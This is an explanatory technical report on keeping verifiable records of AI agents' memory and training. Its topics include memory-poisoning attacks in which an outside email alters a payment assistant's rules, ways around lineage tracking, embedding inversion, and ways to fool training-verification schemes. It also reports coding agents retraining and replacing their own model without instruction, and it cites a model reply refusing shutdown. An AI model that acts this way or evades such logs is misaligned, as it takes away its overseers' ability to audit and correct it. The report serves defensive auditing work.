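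With accurate records, this blocked every attack in their tests and still allowed actions the user had confirmed. When 20% of the provenance was missing, it became overcautious. No attack succeeded, but the success rate on legitimate tasks fell to 81%. False records were more dangerous. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the user confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded.

### Links to the original pages

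An origin set points the owner to session 2 but doesn't record what the email said. For that, the operator has to keep the original text and link each summary to it. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TierMem, a system that keeps the full history in pages of about 1,000 tokens that never change. When a page fills up, the system writes short summaries that link back to it. When a question comes in, a small model called a router decides whether the summaries contain enough detail. If they don't, the agent reads the linked pages, then searches further if necessary.

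Zhu and colleagues designed this because a summary has to leave things out before anyone knows what the next question will be. In their example, a summary reduces a severe peanut allergy to "dietary preferences", and the agent then can't say whether a snack is safe. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, four memory systems that rely on summaries failed on 15% to 23% of questions because the summaries left out evidence that was in the raw text. One of those systems failed for the same reason on almost 30% of questions in LongMemEval.

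TierMem answered 85.1% of the LoCoMo questions correctly, compared with 87.3% for a version that always read the raw pages and 75.5% for one that had only the summaries. It used 54% fewer input tokens than the raw-page version, or about 46% fewer counting the router's own input. The router sent 39% of questions to the raw pages, including 72% of those that needed them. For the other 28%, the agent relied on a summary that wasn't good enough.

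The links improved accuracy. Without them, the system had to search all the raw pages by keyword, and its accuracy on the questions for which it consulted those pages fell from 81.7% to 77.5%. Developers therefore have a reason to keep such links even if nobody audits the agent. The links take an auditor only to a page, and the auditor still has to find the relevant sentence in it.

*Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) uses a similar design for agents that act in physical or simulated spaces. Consolidation changes the agent's own notes but not the recorded history, which includes images. The agent can return to those images if its first description of a scene was wrong.

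Fixed code can consolidate some memories without a language model. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to turn a robot's event log into facts. In the paper's example, a robot fails three times to grip a glass cup with a force of 15 newtons and succeeds twelve times with 25. The code stores a recommended force of 25 newtons, a confidence of 0.83, the number of observations and a pointer to the supporting evidence. Running the same code on the same events always produces the same fact. This works for outcomes that a program can count, but it can't merge an email with an instruction. Qin and colleagues leave a version with a language model for later, because its unpredictability would make audits harder.

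### Weighted parents

MemLineage tries to separate parents that shaped a memory from those that were merely present. It gives each parent a weight w between 0 and 1 and sets a threshold τ. A new entry c then takes the worst trust level among its parents whose weight is above the threshold:

trust(c) = max over parents p of: trust(p) if w(p, c) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Higher numbers mean less trust. In the invoice example, the threshold is 0.3, the owner's message has trust level 0 and the outside email has level 3. If the email's weight is 0.5, the invoice rule gets level 3, and the system can refuse to make a payment based on it. If the email's weight is 0.2, it is below the threshold and the calculation ignores it. The rule then counts as trusted, as long as the assistant's note has no untrusted ancestors. The log lists the email as a parent in both cases, so an auditor can apply a lower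 threshold later.

Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to obtain the weights. The simplest, which they call Coarse, gives a weight of 1 to everything in the model's context. This includes even more than the union rule, because it also counts entries that the model read but didn't merge. The second method uses another language model to judge how much each parent influenced the new text. The third adds up the model's attention to each parent, which requires access to the model's internals.

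A judge's weights can shrink over a chain of summaries until a memory loses its untrusted label, even if the outsider's claim is still in the text. Suppose the judge gives the first link a weight of 0.9, and each later weight is 70% of the one before. The fifth weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3 the memory loses its label at that step. Ouyang and Hou therefore advise a threshold of 0.1 or less for chains of that length. Coarse avoids this problem because it gives every link the same weight.

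In Ouyang and Hou's main experiment, a scripted agent faced three kinds of attack on its memory. Signatures alone stopped only the attack in which the attacker's entries had no valid signature. MemLineage stopped all three, including one in which the agent itself wrote the harmful summary. But it did so with Coarse, and the judge's weights were tested only with numbers Ouyang and Hou had chosen in advance, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real judge can tell which parents mattered. They also ran a few trials with live models. With GPT-5.3-Codex, an unprotected agent took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials, and a protected one never did.

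They found several ways around the system. If the agent writes a memory without declaring its parents, and the software has no recent retrievals to list in their place, the entry is trusted by default. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions that rest on such entries, but it also blocks reminders that the user typed in directly. Tracking origins in finer detail helps, as with Xu and colleagues' claims. In 13 test cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, a system that refused every action with untrusted material in its context completed none of the legitimate actions. A system that checked the source of each detail, such as the recipient and the amount, completed nine and blocked the attacker's values in all 13.

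For text, an operator can check a weight more directly by rerunning the merge without the email and checking whether the rule changes. This would take several runs, because models vary their wording, but each run would need only one model call.

### What embeddings do to the record

An embedding's origins are easy to record if it represents a single entry. The index stores the entry's identifier beside the embedding, which inherits the entry's origin set. A long document may produce hundreds of embeddings, but each can still be traced to that document. The log should also record the name and version of the embedding model, because another model would produce different numbers from the same text.

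The link breaks when a system combines embeddings. Suppose an operator saves space by replacing the embeddings of the owner's message, the outside email and the assistant's note with their average:

v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃) / 3

Countless other sets of three embeddings have the same average, so nobody can recover the members from v alone. Listing the members in the log solves much of this problem, because the operator can embed the logged email again to get v₂ and then compute (3v − v₂) / 2, which is exactly the average of the other two embeddings.

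Removing one item from a learned latent memory is harder. A neural network compresses several items into a few lists of numbers, which a model reads directly without turning them back into text. The network does more than add its inputs together, so the operator can't subtract one of them. To remove the email, the operator would have to run the network again on the other items. The log would need to contain those items and identify the version of the network that compressed them, for instance through a hash chain over its weights.

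### Recovering text from embeddings

If an operator has lost the text but kept the embeddings, some of the text may be recoverable. In 2020, researchers could recover 50% to 70% of the words in a sentence, according to a summary in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026). Morris and colleagues did much better with vec2text, described in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). One network generates a first guess at the text from its embedding. The program then embeds that guess, and a second network uses the difference between the two embeddings to write a better one. After repeated corrections, the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated some of these tests with a single correction step and came within about six points of the original scores.

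Vec2text needs a new pair of networks for every embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method that avoids this. A language model proposes text one token at a time, and the method keeps the versions whose embeddings are closest to the target. The results are less exact, with word overlap on web passages scoring between 50 and 60 out of 100, but they often preserve the meaning. From the embedding of an email about St. Lucie County, the method produced "Congratulations St Lucie printing", followed by a garbled remark about a picture making money, which was the subject of the email. Reconstruction took about 30 seconds per email. GPT-4 classified over 80% of the reconstructions as leaking information about the original, but this counted any leak, however small.

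Later methods need even less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which requires no training or leaked examples. The attacker must still be able to send text to the embedding model and see the embeddings it returns.

The most recent figures for commercial embedding models come from Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*. They trained vec2text on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's model, it exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces. The rates for Mistral's model were lower, between 7.0% and 31.6%. The health-related instructions may have been easier to recover because many follow a stock pattern, such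 as asking for the symptoms of a disease.

These rates are well below the 92% from 2023, but the two experiments used different texts and settings. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and did not search among alternative guesses, so a more determined attacker might recover more. They also did not measure how often the method recovers numbers correctly. For the accounts assistant, correct numbers matter most, because a reconstruction with $500 in place of $900 could be nearly perfect by every other measure.

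Anyone who steals an index of short notes may therefore be able to read many of them, so the operator has to protect the index as carefully as the text. Inversion is much weaker as a replacement for a provenance log. These experiments recovered short texts from embeddings of single texts, and did not test whether inversion can recover the separate texts behind an averaged embedding. An embedding also represents only the words that went into it. An auditor who inverted the embedding of the merged invoice rule would at best recover the rule, with no sign of the email unless the rule mentioned it.

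## Carrying the record across a training step

An origin set can follow the accounts assistant's invoice rule through every merge because the rule is still text with a key in a database. The weights in an adapter have no such keys, so once a program has trained on the rule, the operator can link the new weights to their sources only by recording the training step in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

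### What to log

| What to log | Why a repeat run needs it |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | The size of every change depends on them |
| Optimiser state | Most training programs carry running averages over from earlier steps |
| The exact batches, in order | The same examples in another order give different weights |
| Any text a model wrote from the items, with the prompt and the model version | The program trains on this text, sometimes instead of the original item |
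| The loss, or the reward for each attempt | It determines what the training encouraged |
| Settings | These include the learning rate, the number of passes and the adapter's size |
| Random seeds | Training uses random numbers, for example to shuffle the data |
| Software and hardware versions | Different chips and libraries round numbers differently |
| Resulting weights | The auditor compares the repeat run with them |

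Most of the record takes up little space. The system in *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) writes 32 bytes for each small batch, including the seed, the learning rate and the step number, and keeps the full list of item identifiers in a separate file. A million such records take up 32 megabytes. Weights take up much more space. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 gigabytes, while an adapter of 100 matrix pairs with 48,000 numbers each takes under 10 megabytes. An operator can therefore store every version of an adapter, but only occasional copies of a full model.

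A seed is useful only if the software always turns it into the same sequence of choices. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run that an auditor can replay on a single device. Its software shuffles documents with a random number generator, whose seed depends partly on a hash of the source's name. The developers avoided Python's built-in hash function for this because its results can differ each time the program starts. The software also saves the generator's state, the number of documents it has taken from each source, and any partly filled stretch of training text, so an auditor can start from the middle of the run.

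### Text the model writes for itself

TMEM trains on question-and-answer pairs that the agent writes about its session. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes a related system called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit, and SEAL trains a LoRA adapter on that list.

"Self-Adapting Language Models" reports tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about passages it could not see while answering. The model answered 32.7% correctly before training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding implications that the model had written without practice raised the score to 39.7%, while adding implications from a model that had practised writing them raised it to 47.0%. A log that kept only the passages would therefore omit the implications, which accounted for most of the improvement.

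An implication can also go beyond its source. If an email gives the payment limit as $900, the accounts assistant might write "An invoice for $850 needs no approval" and "The $500 limit is out of date". The email doesn't mention a $500 limit, so the second sentence is partly a guess. The program would still train on both sentences in the same way, and an auditor who read only the email would not find the guess.

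Self-edits are short enough to keep. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, self-edits averaged between about 900 and 3,200 characters, or roughly a page at most. Each one should keep a link to its source item and inherit that item's origin set, as a merged note does.

The log should also cover SEAL's practice rounds. For each passage, the model writes several self-edits, and the program trains a temporary copy of the model on each one and scores the copy on questions about the passage. The program then trains the model to write more self-edits like the best one. An auditor needs the rejected self-edits and the scores, as well as the best self-edit, to see what this training encouraged. The log should record the model version with each score, because the same self-edit might help one version and not the next.

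In another experiment, on grid puzzles, the self-edit chose the learning rate and the number of passes. Practice raised the success rate from 20% to 72.5%, although the test used only eight puzzles. The settings in such a system can change with every update, so a configuration file saved at the start would be wrong for most updates.

### Linking updates in a hash chain

Suppose the assistant makes a disputed payment, and somebody with access to the log replaces the outside email with something harmless. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, proposes a hash chain that would expose the edit. It is called the Merkle Weight Chain, and Nagaraj designed it for validators who check models that keep learning after approval:

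h₀ = Hash(W₀)

hₜ = Hash(Wₜ ‖ hₜ₋₁ ‖ Hash(Bₜ))

W₀ stands for the approved weights, Wₜ for the weights at update t, and Bₜ for the batch of training data logged with them. The symbol ‖ means the program joins the pieces end to end before hashing them. Nagaraj would report each hash with a timestamp and a measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed.

Suppose the assistant's adapter goes through three updates. The first batch comes from the owner's message about the $500 limit, the second from the outside email, and the third from a reminder about due dates. Somebody later changes $900 to $500 in the logged copy of the second batch. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

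| Hash | Computed from | Original log | Edited log |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | W₀ | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| h₁ | W₁, h₀ and the owner's message | 42d9 | 42d9 |
| h₂ | W₂, h₁ and the outside email | b80a | e513 |
| h₃ | W₃, h₂ and the reminder | 19f6 | 8a2c |

If the editor leaves the old hashes in place, the altered email no longer matches b80a. The editor can recompute h₂ and h₃, but the chain then ends in 8a2c instead of 19f6, and an auditor who noted 19f6 before the edit will see that something has changed. The auditor's copy has to be kept where the editor can't reach it, because without that copy anyone who controls the log can rebuild the whole chain undetected.

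The formula is hard to use with large models because recomputing hₜ requires the full weights Wₜ, which Nagaraj considers infeasible to store or transmit after every update. One solution is to replace Wₜ in the formula with Hash(Wₜ). An auditor could then check the links using short hashes, and would need the full weights only for updates that looked suspicious. The formula also omits the settings, seeds and rewards, but an operator could cover them by hashing the whole log entry instead of only the batch.

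A hash shows only whether two pieces of data are the same, so the operator still has to store the readable items beside the chain, along with any text a model made from them. An auditor with only the hash of the email could only guess at its wording and test each guess.

### Integrity, completeness and fidelity

A flawless chain can accompany a false log, because the formula accepts any weights with any batch. An operator could train on the outside email, list the owner's message as the batch, and compute correct hashes for both. An auditor therefore has to check three separate properties of the record:

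| Property | Meaning | Example of a failure | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has altered the record | Somebody edits the logged email after a disputed payment | A hash chain whose latest hash an outsider holds |
| Completeness | The record leaves nothing out | A training run in the background has no entry | A comparison of the weights in use with the latest entry |
| Fidelity | The listed data and settings produced the listed weights | The log lists the owner's message, but the program trained on the email | A repeat of some or all of the training |

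A repeat run can also expose some omissions. If the log leaves out the email that the program trained on, training on the remaining items should give different weights. But the same text gives the same weights wherever it came from, so a repeat run would not reveal that the assistant had written its question-and-answer pairs from an outsider's email. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls the verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the data", and for an agent those claims include where each item came from.

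### Checking fidelity by replay

Repeating an entire training run takes a lot of compute, and two runs may end with different weights even if both were done honestly. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Graphics chips add many numbers in parallel, and not always in the same order.

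*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that repeated training with the same seed did not produce identical weights with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The software's deterministic mode fixed this without added overhead at the scale tested, but it produced different weights from the ordinary mode. An operator who wants exact replays therefore has to switch it on before training.

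The rounding differences stay small over a few steps, and a method called proof-of-learning relies on this. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes it, the trainer saves the weights at intervals, along with the indices of the data used in between and any extra information, such as the optimiser state. A verifier picks some of these intervals, loads the weights saved at the start of each, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the weights saved at the end.

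Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, give the comparison as a ratio:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Here Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the saved weights at the start and end of the segment, Ŵᵢ is the verifier's result, and the double bars denote distance. The numerator is the distance between Wᵢ and Ŵᵢ, and the denominator is the average distance the weights moved. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a set limit.

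The trainer must not know in advance which segments the verifier will choose. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, have the trainer post a hash of each group of saved weights before the random draw. If a fraction s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least:

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

With 20 checks, this is about 88% if a tenth of the run is false, but only about 18% if a hundredth is.

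### How a dishonest trainer can pass

Researchers found ways to produce a log that passes a proof-of-learning check with less work than honest training. A trainer can start from weights already close to the desired ones and claim they were random, or construct training examples that push the weights in a chosen direction. An auditor can rule out a false starting point for an agent's update if the starting weights must match the previous log entry, but constructed examples are harder to rule out.

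Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. The trainer should be unable to find any other dataset that would honestly lead to the same weights, even with a large amount of time. Their main defence makes the random seed depend on the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training items, r is a random number that the trainer picks, and ∘ joins the pieces. The seed determines the order of training, so changing one character in one item reshuffles the order, and the saved weights no longer fit the claimed one. A trainer also can't tailor an item to the weights at a particular step, because the order isn't known until all the items are fixed.

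Choi and colleagues check that order using a side effect of training. Just after a model trains on an item, its loss on that item is unusually low compared with its loss on similar text it hasn't trained on. The difference is largest at the next saved checkpoint and then fades. A verifier can test 1% of the items against neighbouring checkpoints to see whether the model learned them at the time recorded in the log. Together, these new tests use about 1.3% as much computation as the training.

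The protocol from Choi and colleagues works poorly for an agent that learns from a few messages at a time. They say it doesn't apply to online or reinforcement learning, because the trainer doesn't know the data in advance. They allow for training on a series of datasets with a new seed for each, but only if each dataset is too large for the trainer to try out different orders. With only three examples, the trainer could try all six possible orders.

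The verifier also can't use these tests to search for an item that the trainer never declared. Replaying the right segment would expose even a small addition, but the verifier has to know which segment to replay. Choi and colleagues accept that the tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. For the accounts assistant, the only addition that matters may be a single undeclared email.

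### Newer schemes

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) address undeclared data by recording every update. Their software signs each entry and adds it to an append-only chain, together with hashes of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. It then replays a random sample of about 1% of the updates. In tests on a 100-million-parameter model, this caught added, removed and substituted data almost every time once the amount reached what earlier research had found was enough to poison a model.

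Smaller changes can still go undetected. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, a single false update has a 99% chance of being missed. With a hundred false updates, the chance of catching at least one is about 63%. But an agent's adapter may need only a few dozen training steps, so its operator could replay all of them, roughly doubling the compute used for training.

A verifier can also use the record to check whether the trainer used a particular sample or left it out, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) had listed as a subject for future research. The check compares hashes, so it depends on exact wording. If the assistant trained on pairs derived from the email, a query for the email would correctly find that it was not in the training data. The auditor would have to query the pairs, and could do so only if the operator had kept them.

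Hardware differences matter when a firm rents its training from an outside provider. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) run the declared training on several kinds of chip and measure how much honest results differ. They compare gradients, the changes that the training calculation calls for, because differences can shrink by the time they reach the weights. They count a replay that differs by more than the measured range as cheating. Under fixed training settings, this wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest checks. It blocked every attack they tried, including one that used knowledge of the rule to stay inside the permitted range. That attack got past three earlier methods, including proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data, in at least one setting each.

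| Scheme | Reported cost | Tested on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | About 1.3% of training compute, plus any replays | Language models of up to 1 billion parameters | Small additions of data, and learning from live experience |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of one retraining | Networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters | False segments that the random draw misses |
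| Su and colleagues | 14.3% more computation | Language, image and diffusion models | Deviations too small to show in the gradients, and tampering with the optimiser state |
| Liu and Sharma | At most 19% more time and 11% more memory | Language models of up to 2 billion parameters | A few false updates among many, and reliance on a protected program |

Most of the computation in Nguyen and colleagues' method is a complete reference run, which the verifier performs to collect statistics on honest training. These statistics couldn't distinguish an honest run from a fabricated one that copied genuine figures. The replays were the main means of catching cheats and took under 1.5 seconds per submission. In Liu and Sharma's system, a protected program on the trainer's own machine signs the entries. They assume that the trainer can't forge or modify this program. An operator worried about a dishonest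 provider would have to accept that assumption or use slower cryptographic methods.

### Proofs without access to the data

Replays also require the verifier to see the data, which for an agent may include private messages. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by letting the trainer show that a calculation was correct without revealing the inputs. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such a proof can cover each training step on data and weights the trainer has already committed to. Software can then combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run.

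An auditor could then ask questions about the hidden data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the trainer first proves that the committed data produced the committed weights, and auditors later request calculations over them. The owner of the accounts assistant might ask how many training items came from outside the firm. The answer would depend on the items' labels, so it would be only as accurate as the records of their origins.

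Liu and Sharma consider methods for proving a training update usually too slow to be practical, and cite a system that needs just under a second per update for 10 million parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes adapters as the natural starting point, because training them changes only a small part of the model. The proof still has to cover the calculations that pass through the frozen part.

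### Changes that nobody logged

All of these methods check declared training runs, so they can't find a run that has no entry. Weights can also change without any training. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) reports an example from a comparison of small models on a laptop. When Ollama, the program that runs the models, first loaded two of them, it automatically migrated them to new weight files for compatibility. The old files had answered the first requests, and the new ones answered the rest.

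The researchers had recorded the files' hashes only at the start, so their original report listed the wrong weights for some of the answers. They now record the hashes again after each stage of a test. They also plan to record them before and after every request, and to exclude any result for which a hash changes or is missing. In a separate audit, they found that one of their published figures couldn't be reproduced, partly because their software had recorded the code version at the end of the run, and that version hadn't existed when the run began.

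Some agents are designed to train in the background. The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* describes software that checks the user's Google Calendar to find times when it can train, mostly without the user noticing. Users who don't know that a training run took place have no reason to look for a missing log entry.

An agent may also start the training itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) found that coding agents on routine maintenance tasks sometimes retrained and replaced the model they ran on without being told to. A log that depends on the operator's usual training program would not record the retraining if the agent used a different program.

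The operator can close much of this gap by having the serving program hash the weights whenever it loads them, compare the result with the latest log entry, and return no answers if they differ. This check would have blocked the switched files in Ghifiardi and Rachman's test. It would also block weights that an agent had retrained without logging the change, provided that the agent could change neither the log nor the serving program. It would not stop an operator who wrote a false entry for the new weights. An auditor would have to replay the training to expose that.

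## How data attribution traces a behaviour to logged items

Suppose the accounts assistant pays an $850 invoice without asking. A replay can confirm that the logged items and settings produced its adapter, but it cannot show which items led to the payment. Data attribution estimates this by scoring each training item by its effect on a chosen behaviour.

The score concerns a counterfactual: how would the behaviour differ if the item had been absent from training, or had counted for less? Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, express this by giving each item i an importance wᵢ. An importance of 1 means that the item counts as usual, and 0 means that the program never trained on it. If f stands for the behaviour of the trained model, the effect of removing item i is:

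f(trained with wᵢ = 0) − f(trained with wᵢ = 1)

Counterfactual retraining measures this difference directly, but it takes a new training run for every item. Attribution methods try to estimate it more cheaply.

Most of these methods need f to be a number that changes smoothly with the model's weights, so f can't just record whether the assistant paid the invoice. An auditor could instead use the logarithm of the probability that the assistant responds to the invoice by paying it.

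The auditor also has to decide whether to ask about one specific model or about models trained on the same data in general. Training on the same items in a different order gives a different model, so many methods estimate how a newly trained model would behave on average. Ilyas and Engstrom instead ask how one specific model would have behaved if its data had been different and everything else, including the order and the random seeds, had stayed the same. Their question fits a disputed payment better, because the owner wants to know about the specific adapter that made the payment.

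### Influence and resemblance

A text search finds items that resemble an output, whether or not they affected it. A search for "$850" might return an old receipt for that amount and miss the outside email, which mentions only $900. An item can also make a behaviour less likely. For example, training without the owner's message about the $500 limit would probably make the payment more likely.

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) took a method from statistics and used it in deep learning to estimate how training items influence a model's predictions. In one test, a model learned to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Some training images of a 7 made it less likely to recognise another 7, because the model treated the two images as very different. A search for similar images would miss this effect.

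Another of Koh and Liang's tests shows how influence can be more informative than a model's coefficients. They took the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients and removed most of the children, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital. They then trained a simple model on these records to predict who would be readmitted, and it made wrong predictions for many other children. The coefficient for being a child didn't stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones. But when they calculated each patient's influence on one of the wrong predictions, each of the four children scored 30 to 40 times higher than the next most influential patient.

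### The influence-function estimate

Koh and Liang's derivation starts with a model that has finished training on n items, z₁ to zₙ. As before, θ stands for the model's weights, and L(z, θ) is the loss on item z. Training has found the weights θ̂ that make the average loss R as small as possible:

R(θ) = [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)] / n

Now add a small extra amount, ε, of the loss on one item z. The best weights move from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ, and the derivation finds Δ in four steps:

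1. At a minimum, the average loss is flat in every direction. Its gradient ∇R(θ̂), the list of its slopes with respect to each weight, is therefore zero.
2. The new total is also flat at its own minimum, so ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
3. If Δ is small, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is close to HΔ. H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each slope changes as each weight moves, which describes the curvature of the average loss. The second term is close to ε∇L(z, θ̂), which uses the item's gradient at the old weights.
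4. So HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). Multiplying by the inverse H⁻¹ is the matrix version of dividing by H.

Each item already makes up 1/n of the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. To turn the change in weights into a change in behaviour, multiply it by ∇f(θ̂), the slopes of the behaviour with respect to each weight:

effect of removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

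The raised T means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The item's gradient, ∇L(z, θ̂), describes how the item pulls on each weight, and the pull tends to be strong for items that the model still predicts badly. The behaviour's gradient, ∇f(θ̂), describes how much a change in each weight affects the behaviour. H⁻¹ accounts for the other items, because a pull moves the model further in directions that they hardly constrain.

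### A model with one number

Suppose a model is a single number, m, and learns the mean of four payment limits: 500, 500, 500 and 900. The loss on a limit x is ½(m − x)², and the average loss is lowest at m = 600. The behaviour is the value of m itself, so ∇f is 1. The curvature H is also 1.

The gradient of the loss on the 900 is 600 − 900 = −300, so the estimated effect of removing the 900 is ¼ × (−300) = −75. But the mean of the remaining three limits is 500, so the true effect is −100.

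The difference comes from step 3, which treats the item's gradient and the curvature as fixed. Each limit supplies a quarter of the curvature, so only ¾ remains without the 900, and the other three limits pull the value further than the estimate allows for. Dividing −75 by ¾ gives exactly −100. Lowering the importance of the 900 gradually shows the error building up:

| Importance of the 900 | Value after retraining | First-order estimate |
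|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 557.1 | 562.5 |
| 0 | 500 | 525 |

The estimate follows a straight line from the starting point and so misses the curve in the true value. With 1,000 limits instead of four, the estimate for a single removal would be only 0.1% too small. Removing several items at once makes the error larger. The estimated effect of removing one of the 500s is +25, so the estimate for removing two is +50. The actual increase is 100, because the mean of the remaining 500 and 900 is 700.

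### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian, H, is too large to store for a real model. For an adapter with 4.8 million numbers, it would have about 23 trillion entries and take up 46 terabytes at two bytes each. Koh and Liang avoided building it by repeatedly multiplying H by one list of numbers at a time until they had a good approximation of H⁻¹∇f(θ̂). They could then reuse that result for every item, so each further score needs only that item's gradient.

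This still took too long for large language models. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. It treats each layer of the model separately and builds the layer's curvature matrix from two much smaller matrices. They needed to fit it only once per model, and applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

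The assumption in step 1 also fails for language models, because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Many directions have almost no curvature, so dividing by their curvature gives unrealistically large results. Grosse and colleagues therefore added a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. Their scores estimate how the finished model would shift if it had to fit one more item while staying close to its present weights and outputs, rather than how it would have turned out after retraining.

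Most of the remaining computation came from the number of items. Calculating a gradient for every sequence in a pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining, and a simple implementation would repeat this for each behaviour. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the computation. One used a keyword search to select 10,000 candidates to score, but the search again favoured items that resembled the behaviour. The other compressed the gradients of many behaviours so that one pass over the items could serve them all.

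One test of the method used a reply in which an AI assistant refused to be shut down. In an 810-million-parameter model, the top-scoring sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but had little to do with its subject. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top result was a science-fiction scene about a lonely computer whose crew is leaving, and it shared few words with the reply.

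### Following the training run

An influence function uses only the final weights, so an item's place in the training order makes no difference to its score. But the order can matter a great deal. Suppose the one-number model starts at 500 and trains on one limit at a time, moving halfway towards it at each step. Leaving out the 900 always gives a final value of 500. Its effect depends on where it appears:

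| Position of the 900 | Final value | Effect of skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 525 | −25 |
| Second | 550 | −50 |
| Third | 600 | −100 |
| Last | 700 | −200 |

Trajectory methods take the order into account. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give a formula for the effect of leaving item z out of the update at step s. In slightly simplified notation:

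effect ≈ η ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ Pₛ ∇L(z, θₛ)

Here θₛ is the weights just before that step, θ̂ is the final weights, and η is the step size. Pₛ is the product of a factor (I − ηHₜ) for every later step t, where Hₜ is the curvature at that step and I is the identity matrix. The formula takes the change that the item made to the weights, applies the effect of each later step, and measures how much the remaining change affects the behaviour. In the one-number model, each later step halves the change. If the 900 comes second, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (500 − 900) = −50, as in the table.

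The calculation requires a record of the training run, but the model need not have reached a minimum. Deng and colleagues point out that anyone with the training log can match the formula to the actual batches, their order and the learning rates. The optimiser is harder to match because most of these formulas assume the simple updates described above, while developers usually train language models with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each weight's update. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW, and its scores agreed better with retraining in all four settings they tested. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the item.

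Some methods reduce compute by simplifying the training trajectory. TracIn multiplies the gradients of the item and the behaviour at several saved checkpoints and sums the results, but it doesn't track how later steps changed the item's effect. SOURCE, described in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), divides the training run into segments and treats the curvature within each as constant.

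### Replaying the run backwards

MAGIC differentiates the whole training program instead of approximating its curvature. It treats training as a chain of states, each of which contains the weights and the optimiser's running averages, and works backwards through them:

1. At the final state, compute how the behaviour would respond to a small change in each number.
2. Load the state before the last step and the batch used in that step. Compute how the importance of each item in the batch affected the next state, and through it the behaviour. Add the result to the item's score.
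3. Work out how the behaviour would respond to small changes in this earlier state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the beginning of the run.

Exact attribution needs every training state in reverse order, and storing them all would take too much space. The REPLAY algorithm saves a few states and rebuilds the others by rerunning training from the nearest earlier one. According to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), this works because deterministic training produces the same states every time. A run of 1,000 steps would need roughly 30 saved states and 3,000 extra steps, or fewer states and more steps. Exact attribution is therefore possible because of the same determinism that lets an auditor check a log.

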